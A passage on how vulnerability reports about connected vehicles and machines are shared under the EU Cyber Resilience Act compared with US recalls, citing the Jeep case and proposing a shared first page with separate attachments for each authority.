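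The act partly protects against this. ENISA adds a reported vulnerability to the public EU database only after a fix exists and the maker agrees. CSIRTs can also hold back notifications from one another in certain cases, under a delegated act listed on the European Commission's *CRA reporting* page. US recall reports, by contrast, are public. In the Jeep case, Sprint began blocking the dangerous connections the day before Fiat Chrysler announced the recall. Blocking before announcing is sensible when a temporary block is available.

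A workable compromise is to send every authority the same first page, with separate attachments. The page would give the time, the vehicles or machines affected, the observed behaviour, the current restrictions and a shared reference number. Only the CSIRT would get the details needed to repeat the attack, and only the safety authority would get the full braking data. A manufacturer can already organise its own records this way, but the shared number helps only if the authorities agree to use it.
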